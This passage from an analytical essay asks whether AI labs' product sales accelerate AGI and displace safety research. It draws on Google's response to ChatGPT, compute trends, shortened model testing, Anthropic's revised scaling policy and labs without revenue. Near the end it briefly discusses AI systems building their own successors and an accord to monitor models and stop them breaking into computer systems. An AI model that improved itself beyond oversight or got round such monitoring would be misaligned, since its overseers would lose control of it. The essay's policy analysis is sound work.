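Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help AGI go well. The team had already published disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating a network's internal activity into simpler parts. Because two teams at different companies gave up much of the same long-term programme, technical difficulty is a more plausible explanation than a decision by one company's managers.

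Commercial pressure could still have contributed to the change of direction. A company that sells AI needs to explain its models' misbehaviour to customers and governments, and the people who can do that might otherwise work on basic questions. Interpretability researchers outside commercial laboratories should have been slower to change direction if product deadlines were the main cause, but should have changed direction too if the main cause was technical difficulty. Comparing Anthropic with Google DeepMind can't distinguish these explanations, because both companies sell frontier models.

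Short forecasts can also lead researchers to abandon long-term work without any pressure from managers. Suppose a quick project will produce 1 unit of useful safety knowledge within a year, while a fundamental programme will produce 5 units after six years, but only if T has not arrived by then. If researchers think there is a 50 percent chance that T is more than six years away, the fundamental programme has an expected value of 2.5 units and is the better choice. At 10 percent, its expected value falls to 0.5 units, and the quick project is better.

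A team that cares only about safety would make the same choice. If early sales bring T forward, they make long-term safety research less worthwhile, and can displace it even at a laboratory that gives its safety researchers all the chips they ask for.

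## What happened after major product releases

ChatGPT is the best-documented test of whether early sales bring T forward. OpenAI released it on November 30, 2022, and journalists reported in detail how rival companies reacted.

### How Google and Microsoft responded

Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, that could rival ChatGPT, and its researchers had developed the technology behind both. In The New York Times that December, Grant and Metz gave reasons why Google might hesitate to put LaMDA in its search engine. Chatbots mixed fact with fiction and could produce hate speech, which might damage the company's brand. They also left less room for advertising, which had brought in more than 80 percent of Google's revenue the year before.

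Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's management declared a "code red". Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, redirected the work of many groups, and the company reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help develop and release AI products before a conference expected in May 2023.

The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) reports that after ChatGPT came out, Google's whole agenda changed in nine days. Its top lawyer had to persuade the executives who reviewed new technology to drop their usual caution. The newspaper interviewed more than 80 executives and researchers and found a similar change at other large technology companies. These companies had already been developing similar systems, but fear of rogue chatbots and lawsuits had slowed them until ChatGPT's release.

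By January 2023 Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products that year, according to Slashdot's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (2023), which quotes the Times. In a company presentation, Google described a "Green Lane" for approving AI products faster and said it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take. Altman said publicly that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and promised that OpenAI would accept less and less risk as its models became more powerful.

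This is strong evidence of crowding out, because Google moved safety staff to product work and the reports attribute the move to ChatGPT. The reports don't include how many people moved or how many went back after May. Because the move happened at Google rather than at OpenAI, which released ChatGPT, OpenAI's safety share wouldn't reflect it.

Microsoft's position was different because it competed with Google and had invested in OpenAI since 2019. Brain Drip, an online timeline, records that Microsoft invested at least another $10 billion in January 2023. On February 7 it introduced the Bing chatbot that users came to know as Sydney. Neuron Makers quotes its chief executive, Satya Nadella, telling The Verge about Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." But according to press reports, Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing a new investment in October 2022, before ChatGPT was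 released, so ChatGPT can't have been the only reason for the investment.

### How quickly rivals caught up

The dates and scores below come from Epoch AI, which combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For comparison, a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is closely related to the first ChatGPT model, scored 113.

| Model | Company | Months after ChatGPT | Score |
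|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 3.5 | 126.2 |
| PaLM 2 (large version) | Google | 5.5 | 114.7 |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | 7.5 | 119.5 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Meta | 7.5 | 113.6 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Google | 12.5 | 116.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 15 | 126.5 |

Rivals released something comparable to the first ChatGPT within months, but took 15 months to match GPT-4. To respond to ChatGPT, they mostly had to decide to release systems that already existed or were well under way. This fits Christiano's view that ChatGPT mattered because people had underestimated existing models.

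The number of competitors grew too. Mistral, xAI, 01.AI and DeepSeek were all founded in 2023 and later released models that appear in Epoch AI's index. In the race model of Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, new entrants bring AGI sooner and make it more dangerous. Some of the founders would surely have started AI companies without ChatGPT, though perhaps later or with less money. Soon after ChatGPT's release, Fortune described an "investor frenzy" that had given OpenAI a reported valuation of $29 billion.

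### Money and chips

Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023 and then grew by about 70 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI (2026) estimates that quarterly sales of AI chips, measured in computing power, grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. The companies that own the largest data centres have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

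If the computing power of new chips had grown 2.5-fold in 2023 without ChatGPT, as it did in later years, sales would have reached their actual level about a year late (the actual sixfold growth divided by 2.5 is 2.4, or almost exactly one more year of growth). This estimate may be too high, because Nvidia was introducing a much better chip, the H100, and would have sold a lot of them anyway. It may also be too low, because the later 2.5-fold annual growth took place during the boom and might have been slower without ChatGPT.

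Chips could arrive a year early without bringing T forward by anything like a year, because frontier developers use only part of the supply. Even at the end of 2025, the five with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's chips. The rest went to other uses, such as smaller language models and the systems that choose what people see on social media. A year's advance in the supply of chips is therefore not directly comparable to the weeks or months by which Christiano and Habryka thought ChatGPT had brought AGI forward.

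### Did training compute grow faster?

If the boom sped up frontier development itself, the compute used to train the largest models might have grown faster after 2022. In 2022, Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. In May 2024, it repeated the analysis with three times as much data and found growth of 4.1-fold a year over the whole period and 4.4-fold a year from February 2022 onwards.

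Epoch AI also projected forward from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, to see whether later models were larger than the old trend implied. The figures are in units of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

| Model | Projected, growth of 4-fold a year | Projected, growth of 5-fold a year | Estimated actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini Ultra (December 2023) | 4 | 8 | 5 |

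GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra are both about where the earlier trend would put them. Only Gemini Ultra tests whether ChatGPT's release changed that trend, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before the release. Epoch AI's 2026 figures show training compute for frontier language models growing fivefold a year since 2020, but they don't include a separate rate for the years after ChatGPT.

Training compute for the most capable models has grown by less than fivefold a year. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of them used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Fivefold annual growth would have given a factor of about 56. Epoch AI thinks competition led OpenAI to make GPT-5, released in August 2025, smaller than GPT-4.5 and train it with less compute. OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve models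 after their main training, but using it on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time than competition allowed.

This evidence shows no clear speedup in the growth of training compute after ChatGPT, but it is weak. The 90 percent confidence interval for growth since February 2022 runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year, so the rate could have doubled without being detected. Epoch AI tested several curves that allow for an acceleration. For notable models, none fit clearly better than steady growth, but Epoch AI couldn't rule out an acceleration.

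The trend may also have stayed steady only because of ChatGPT. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending. If compute grows 4.4-fold a year and chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, spending has to more than triple annually, which makes it almost 40 times as high after three years. Laboratories couldn't have kept that up for long without the money that products attract. Without ChatGPT, growth might have slowed in 2023 or 2024. If so, ChatGPT could have had a large effect on T even if a graph of training compute shows no change in the trend.

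The same data also show a clearer slowdown around 2018, when growth among the ten largest models fell to about 4.2-fold a year. Epoch AI considers it a plausible explanation, but isn't confident, that researchers had until then been using up a compute overhang. Their experiments were small compared with the computers available, so they could scale up quickly just by using more of them. This would be an example from within AI of the effect Altman warned about, but the rapid growth lasted for years and wasn't the sudden jump his argument depends on.

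### Did capability grow faster?

Capability did speed up, but well after ChatGPT. The highest score on Epoch AI's index hardly moved between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. In one analysis, Epoch AI puts progress at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. A different division of the data gives 6 points a year for ordinary models and 14 for the best scores since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. (A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and its developers train it largely by rewarding correct solutions.)

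Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found the same thing with other measures. Progress accelerated on three of the four, and the best fit was a jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by progress two to three times as fast. Those three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, a set of unusual programming tasks with few attempts allowed, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of earlier data.

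That is 16 to 22 months after ChatGPT, and a new training method is the obvious explanation. Money from the boom may have paid for the experiments behind the method, or OpenAI may have needed a better product and looked harder for one. Researchers might also have found the method at about the same time without ChatGPT. The capability index goes back only to December 2021, and Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The data therefore don't help much, because there is little from before ChatGPT to compare with.

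Even with better data, dates alone couldn't settle the question. The H100, new image generators and GPT-4 all arrived within about a year of ChatGPT, and any of them could have drawn in money. We also can't compare what happened with a similar AI industry in which OpenAI kept ChatGPT to itself. The case for a causal effect therefore rests on what Google's managers wrote and did at the time, which is good evidence about launches and staff but much weaker evidence about the date of T.

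### DeepSeek's free model

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone could download. It scored 139.7 on Epoch AI's index, three points below OpenAI's o1, released five weeks earlier, and four points above the o1 preview from September 2024. Investors worried that cheap models would need fewer chips, and Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in a day.

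Altman responded to R1 by writing on social media that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Several models came out soon after R1, though the timing alone does not show that R1 set off a race. Google released a reasoning model on January 21, OpenAI released o3-mini on January 31, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 came out in the last week of February.

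R1 can't have prompted the development of most of these models. Google's model appeared one day after R1, and OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December and planned to release it at the end of January. If GPT-4.5 took at least 90 days to train, as Epoch AI assumed when it estimated the cost, OpenAI had started well before R1 came out. DeepSeek may still have changed a few launch dates by days or weeks, as Altman's remark suggests.

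Spending plans show even less of a reaction. Capital spending by the largest data-centre owners rose 70 percent in 2025, close to what Epoch AI calls a relatively steady rate. Investors' fear that R1 would reduce demand for chips was wrong, at least for that year, but there was no extra surge in spending either. Annual totals could hide companies that changed their plans in opposite directions.

DeepSeek gave away R1's weights and still put pressure on its rivals, so a laboratory can do this without charging customers, by showing what is possible. Four months earlier, OpenAI's preview of o1 had shown DeepSeek that reasoning models worked. Critics who want laboratories to stop selling should therefore also worry about free releases and impressive announcements.

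OpenAI declared its own "code red" in December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3. In a memo, Altman promised staff that a new reasoning model would come out the following week and said it beat Gemini 3 in internal tests (Goldman 2025, Fortune). GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, four weeks after GPT-5.1. Here too, the model already existed when the company reacted. A laboratory can do little in a week to speed up a training run that takes months, but it can release a finished model sooner. Competition is therefore most likely to shorten the period between training and release, when testers do much of their work.

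### Time for testing

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. For about seven months its staff and outside experts tested the model and tried to make it safer.

OpenAI spent much less time testing GPT-4o. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's safety team had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date the company's leaders had already set. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners. It launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, a day before Google released a new version of Gemini and in the same week Leike resigned.

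In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to evaluate its newest models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

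OpenAI's reply is reasonable up to a point. A computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, and a week of testing in 2025 may have been worth much more than a week in 2022. But automated tests look for problems people have already thought of. If testers need two months to discover a new kind of problem, running the old tests faster won't replace that time. Nobody outside the company can say how many dangers the shorter tests missed, because the testers who would have found them had less time to look.

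Release dates give indirect evidence of how long companies tested their models in 2026. From GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, OpenAI released a new main model every seven or eight weeks on average. Anthropic released a new Opus model about every two months, from Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Opus 5 in July 2026. On February 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The intervals between releases don't equal testing times, because a company can test one model while it trains the next, and a small update may need less testing than a new model. But a company that tested each of these models for seven months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, would have been testing three or four at once.

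Anthropic has described the same difficulty with its own models. They pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that they pose little risk of helping someone make a weapon. Passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, either. To find out whether it is, Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. Anthropic (2026) also says such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

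Delaying a release also sets a developer back more than it used to. GPT-4 spent seven months in testing and then led Epoch AI's index for about a year, so OpenAI lost little by the delay. Epoch AI notes that no later model has led for much more than three months. The Decoder counts 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median time at the top of about seven weeks. When the best score rises 14 points a year, a model held back for seven months comes out about 8 points behind the frontier, roughly the difference between the best model of December 2025 and the best of June 2026.

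### Promises that depend on rivals

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the policy's commitment to pause development. Semafor sums up this commitment as a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Anthropic had answered doubts about its incentives, such as Matuschak's, with promises of this kind.

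In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. In the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the promises to delay depend on what competitors do. Most of them apply only to a "highly capable" model, which roughly means one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that is helping to double the pace of AI progress.

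| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

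The table doesn't cover the main case studied in race models, where a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases outside the table but doesn't promise one. The first commitment also lasts only as long as the lead. If future leads are as short as recent ones on Epoch AI's index, the delay would last weeks.

In explaining the change, Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer). Anthropic had hoped to use its thresholds to persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds turned out to be too ambiguous and governments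 moved slowly. Some of the strictest safeguards may also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest standard of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible".

Defenders of early sales also use the argument about a careless rival to justify staying at the frontier. In both cases, the weakness is the assumption that a careful laboratory's research at the frontier is worth more than the time its absence would gain. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up its promise before the promise had been tested.

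Supporters of the change pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. Critics answered that the company had let people believe the commitment was unconditional. Both may be right, but a promise gives little protection in a race if the company can withdraw it when competition intensifies.

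To comply with its old policy, Anthropic built classifiers that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It has used this level of protection since May 2025, while selling its models, at a cost it considers reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first version. The new policy adds a report on risks every three to six months and, in some circumstances, outside reviewers. So competition didn't stop Anthropic from adopting safeguards it could maintain while releasing models, but Anthropic gave up the promise that might have required it to stop releasing them.

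It is harder to say how much sales contributed to this. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it rewrote the policy in the middle of that quarter. A pause would have put a lot of income at risk. But the company blamed competitors and governments, not its customers, and a laboratory without customers could have made the same argument about a careless rival. The link to sales is stronger if the critics are right that successful products created those competitors.

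### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

Less than two months after the rewrite, Anthropic did more than its new policy clearly required. Its model Claude Mythos Preview had found critical security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and in April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release it to the public. Instead, it gave cybersecurity companies access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

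A company driven only by short-term sales would probably have found a way to sell its best model more widely, so this is evidence against the view that a laboratory with customers can't limit a model's release. But several things made that restraint easier.

- Anthropic had other models to sell. It released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public on April 16, and its revenue in the second quarter was about two and a half times that of the first.
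- It was short of chips. By May it had agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for the use of data centres, so serving Mythos Preview to everyone would probably have meant serving less of something else.
- The danger was immediate and easy to trace. If criminals had used the model to attack banks or hospitals, everyone would have known whose model it was, and many of the victims would have been Anthropic's customers.

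OpenAI also had a lead and a weaker model to sell, ChatGPT, during its long delay with GPT-4. Anthropic had neither advantage when it kept the first Claude for research in 2022, and OpenAI won the public's attention. A laboratory with a lead and a good second-best product can apparently hold back a stronger model for a few months. This supports the case for early sales, since income can pay for delays as well as research, but the support is weaker if products also shorten leads.

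The restriction also applied only to customers. Anthropic had already trained Mythos Preview, and Project Glasswing did not prevent the company from using the model in its own research or training a stronger one. When Anthropic announced what the model could do, competitors learned what was possible, much as they would have from a product launch. So the decision probably did little to delay T.

It did buy time in a more limited sense, because defenders could start repairing software before the public had access to the model. How much time they had depended on other laboratories. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on April 23, which took first place on Epoch AI's index, and Anthropic regained first place on June 9 with Claude Fable 5. An overall score doesn't measure how well a model finds security flaws, so neither date shows exactly when the head start ended. Companies with old software to fix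 probably had months at most.

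## Laboratories funded without product sales

Anthropic could afford to hold back Claude Mythos Preview partly because it had other models to sell. Four laboratories have done advanced AI research with little or no product income: OpenAI as a non-profit, DeepMind before 2023, Anthropic before Claude went on sale, and Safe Superintelligence. They are the closest thing to a comparison group for laboratories that sell products.

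### OpenAI on donations

OpenAI started in December 2015 with a $1 billion funding commitment from Altman, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and others, according to TIME. TechStory, citing tax filings, reports that OpenAI received $133.2 million in donations through 2021, about 13 percent of the commitment.

Few people were funding OpenAI in November 2017, judging by Brockman's notes from the time. OpenAI published the notes in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) while fighting a lawsuit from Musk, so it had an interest in which passages people saw. According to the notes, Musk complained that he had supplied 70 percent of the cash while some of the donors named on OpenAI's website had given nothing. He also predicted that donors would run away when they heard that OpenAI would eventually need $10 billion. But Brockman thought OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and wrote that more money wouldn't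 make it move faster at that point, so it was short of money for its future plans more than for its current research.

Musk suspended his quarterly donations to OpenAI in 2017, when he and the other founders fell out over who would control it. In 2018 OpenAI raised just under $50 million against a goal of $100 million, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. That nearly covered the $51 million in expenses WTOP reports for that year. Donors could apparently support a laboratory of that size, but not one that planned to spend billions.

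Donors can also pull researchers away from their work, even at a lab with no customers. OpenAI says that in early 2017 Musk asked for a team to help fix Tesla's self-driving software. Four people, including Sutskever and Brockman, spent significant time on it, and one of them then left to work for Tesla.

OpenAI changed its form partly because donations fell short, but Brockman also wrote in his notes that he and Sutskever wanted a public benefit corporation, and he ranked a well-funded non-profit second. In 2019 OpenAI set up its capped-profit company, arguing that it needed billions of dollars. Investors therefore replaced donors more than a year before OpenAI began selling access to its models in June 2020.

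By then the non-profit had worked at the frontier and produced important safety research while spending about $50 million a year. In 2017 it and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems from human comparisons, which later became RLHF. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, one of the most capable language models of its day. Both results also helped to advance capabilities.

### DeepMind and its owner

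Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's British accounts show losses of about £470 million in 2018 and £477 million in 2019. In 2019 Alphabet, Google's parent company, also wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. DeepMind reported a profit in 2020, but almost all its income came from other Alphabet companies, and ultimately from advertising, so the profit depended on how much Alphabet chose to pay it.

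This gave DeepMind time to work on problems with no obvious customer. Its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and in 2020 AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as experiments could. Two of its researchers later shared a Nobel Prize for that work. DeepMind also had a safety team, which built simple test environments for unsafe behaviour and collected cases of AI systems achieving their assigned goals in ways nobody wanted. In 2022 DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained to follow rules and cite evidence, but did not release it to the public.

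In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. The combined laboratory built the Gemini models that Google sells, and later restricted what its researchers could publish. DeepMind kept its funding but lost much of its distance from products, under pressure from demand for another company's product. An owner may be willing to pay for long-term research only until a rival's product threatens its main business. Critics of early sales can reasonably count this effect on a rival laboratory among the harms of releasing ChatGPT.

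### Anthropic before Claude went on sale

Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021 and another $580 million in April 2022. Most of the second sum came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and people connected with it. Anthropic began selling Claude in March 2023.

In those two years it published some of its best-known safety research. It tried to explain the internal workings of small language models, used RLHF to train a helpful and harmless assistant, and developed constitutional AI, which trains a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. This is good evidence that a laboratory didn't need customers to do useful safety research in 2022.

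This evidence is much weaker for later years. The $704 million would have covered about a year and a half of computing at Anthropic's 2023 rate, before salaries, and the computing bill was growing about fourfold a year. FTX, Anthropic's largest backer, collapsed in November 2022, so Anthropic could not have raised more money from it.

Anthropic chose not to release the first Claude in the spring of 2022, partly because it feared starting a race. Amodei has since said that this was probably very costly commercially and that Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, so Anthropic's decision didn't prevent the race and delayed the first hugely popular chatbot by perhaps half a year.

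### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. SSI planned to take a "straight shot" to safe superintelligence, selling nothing until it was built.

Investors were willing to fund SSI without product sales. *What SSI's $5 Billion Valuation Really Means* (Peers) reports that SSI raised its first $1 billion when it was three months old and had ten employees. Fortune (2025) reported in February that SSI, which had no revenue, was in talks to raise money at a valuation of over $30 billion, six times its $5 billion valuation the previous September. It then raised $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation.

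In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever explained why he thought $3 billion was enough. He said that companies with products spend much of their compute on inference and need engineers and salespeople. Their researchers have to work on product features, and their research compute is split between many projects. Once all that is subtracted, he said, SSI's disadvantage is much smaller.

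Patel objected that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. The accounts support him. OpenAI spent more on research compute than on inference in 2024, and serving paying customers made up at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in early 2026, so both companies still outspend SSI on compute when inference is excluded.

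The point about divided attention is stronger. Suppose SSI spends $1 billion a year on research compute and a rival spends $8 billion. If the rival divides its budget equally among eight lines of work, SSI can match its spending on one of them. Sutskever also pointed out that new ideas have often needed little compute. Researchers built AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the current AI boom, on two graphics chips. No experiment in the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64 chips.

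Patel replied that people learned how good the transformer was by testing it at larger and larger scales. He asked how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, would recognise the right one without much compute. Sutskever answered that SSI had enough compute to convince itself and others. Eight months later, when NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment that would help increase SSI's compute tenfold, Sutskever said SSI had research "worthy of scaling up". Both men may be right if a laboratory can find an idea with little compute but needs far more to prove it at full size. Such a laboratory could do the early work without customers, but would need much more money when its results mattered most.

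### Sutskever on gradual release

Asked in the interview whether SSI would still go straight for superintelligence, Sutskever said "Maybe". He still saw an advantage in staying out of a market that forces difficult trade-offs on everyone in it. But he thought superintelligence might take a long time, and guessed 5 to 20 years for a system that learns as well as a person. He had also come to think it more important to release AI gradually and in advance.

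His reason was that people, including most AI researchers, can't imagine systems much stronger than the ones they see. He expected that seeing powerful AI would make companies more cautious, lead rivals to cooperate on safety and make governments want to act. Patel added that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them and fixed what went wrong. Sutskever said that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release.

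This is a notable concession to Altman's argument for learning from use, since it comes from the founder of a laboratory designed to avoid the market. But it mostly supports showing AI, and SSI could show a model without charging for it. A demonstration that alerts a government would also alert competitors. Sutskever expected that when one company releases something new, its rivals won't know how it works but will learn that it is possible and try to work it out.

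NVIDIA's July 2026 announcement of its investment still described SSI as having "one goal and one product". It did not disclose the amount, which press reports put at $5 billion. Estimates of SSI's total funding conflict. The Chinese technology publication 智东西, in *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), cites a PitchBook figure of $7 billion before the NVIDIA deal, while Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives the same figure a month after the deal. The total could therefore be between about $7 billion and $12 billion. Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in two to four months.

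Globes also reports that SSI has more than 50 employees and that its investors are thought to be pressing for progress towards a product. One investor, Gavin Baker, said in late August that SSI would launch its first language model within days, but no launch had been publicly confirmed by early December. If the reported pressure is real, investors can push a laboratory towards the market before it has any customers.

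### How the four compare

| | Money | Freedom of research | Public safety research | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015–2019 | $133 million in donations, mostly in this period | Wide, though its main donor borrowed staff | Early work on learning from human preferences | Just over three years |
| DeepMind, 2014–2023 | About £950 million in losses in 2018 and 2019 alone | Wide until its owner needed a rival to ChatGPT | The same early work, and tests for unsafe behaviour | Nine years under Google |
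| Anthropic, 2021–2023 | $704 million | Wide | Interpretability, RLHF, constitutional AI | About two years |
| SSI, 2024– | $7 billion to $12 billion | Wide so far | Little or none | Two and a half years so far |

DeepMind lasted longest without product sales because it belonged to a rich, profitable company. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two start-ups that published the most safety research for their money, did so when frontier models were still fairly cheap to build, and neither could have stayed at the frontier on the income it had then.

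SSI probably has more money than the other two start-ups had without sales, but outsiders have learned the least from it. Sutskever declined to explain his main technical idea to Patel, saying that circumstances made it hard to discuss. NVIDIA says it invested after "rare access" to SSI's research, which remains secret from almost everyone else. SSI may have found something important for safety, but other laboratories can't use it yet. Evidently, a laboratory without customers can still fear competitors enough to keep its research private.

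Four cases can't support a much stronger conclusion than this, and they aren't independent, since Sutskever co-founded both OpenAI and SSI, and several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. All four also succeeded in raising money, and nobody has counted the researchers who wanted to start such a laboratory and couldn't. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence reportedly valued at $32B* attributes SSI's funding to investors' appetite for start-ups led by prominent researchers. A less famous founder with the same plan and ten employees would have been very unlikely to raise $1 billion.

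SSI's funding also probably depends on other companies' sales. Its investors put in money after ChatGPT had shown how large the market might be, and one of them, NVIDIA, earns its money by selling chips to companies that serve that market. Globes expects SSI to return NVIDIA's investment by buying its chips. But Anthropic's first backers invested before ChatGPT, and Microsoft promised OpenAI $1 billion in 2019, when OpenAI had no product. Some investors will therefore fund a laboratory before anyone has proved a market, but those early sums were far below the cost of a frontier laboratory in 2026.

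### Public money

Governments could pay for research without expecting a product or a return. They already support a good deal of safety research at universities, and in 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and its partners started a £15 million fund for alignment research. The fund can pay for many projects on small or publicly available models, but it is a small fraction of the $300 million or more that Anthropic probably spent on safety compute in the third quarter of 2026.

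A government could also build advanced AI itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that "cautious public entry" into the race improves welfare in some environments. UChicago Harris says a public project that put safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and make private companies more careful. It also says Switzerland is pursuing a similar model.

The earlier invented example (safe AGI worth 100 to the winner, doom a loss of 300 for every firm) suggests why companies might become more careful. In that example, a firm raced for an expected −20 because losing to an equally dangerous rival meant −90. If the rival is instead a public project with a 5 percent risk of doom, losing to it is worth −15, so the firm would rather lose than win with a dangerous system at −20. Winning would be worth 80 if the firm reduced its own risk to 5 percent, so it still has a reason to compete,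 but only if it can do so fairly safely.

That depends on the project being both cautious and likely to succeed. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) predicts that a project led by the US government would probably aim to reach AGI before America's adversaries. Such a project wouldn't need customers, but it would have a strong reason to hurry, and private companies might speed up in response. The paper supports staying ahead of authoritarian states, but it recommends that the project's leaders keep the option of giving up on building AGI quickly if they find compelling evidence that they can't do it safely. It recommends preparing for this with procedures for an emergency pause and plans for diplomacy with the adversaries.

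## Calls for limits that bind every laboratory

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if its competitors verifiably did the same. By December, leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had proposed limits for every frontier laboratory, and six companies had signed a safety agreement at the White House. These texts are useful evidence about competition because they come from people it affects, but those people also have an interest in the rules they propose.

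### What each proposal would limit

Anthropic's June essay, *When AI builds itself*, is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic said this had not happened yet, but that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. This would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions.

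That September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a milder measure in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Laboratories would improve their models more slowly without halting training. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law that would include speed limits on AI's use in AI research. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one.

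The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, sets no limit on the speed of AI development. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA agreed to monitor what their models can do, keep those models from breaking into computer systems, and have their controls audited. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan's finding that the accord would not slow a race follows from the lack of a limit on speed.

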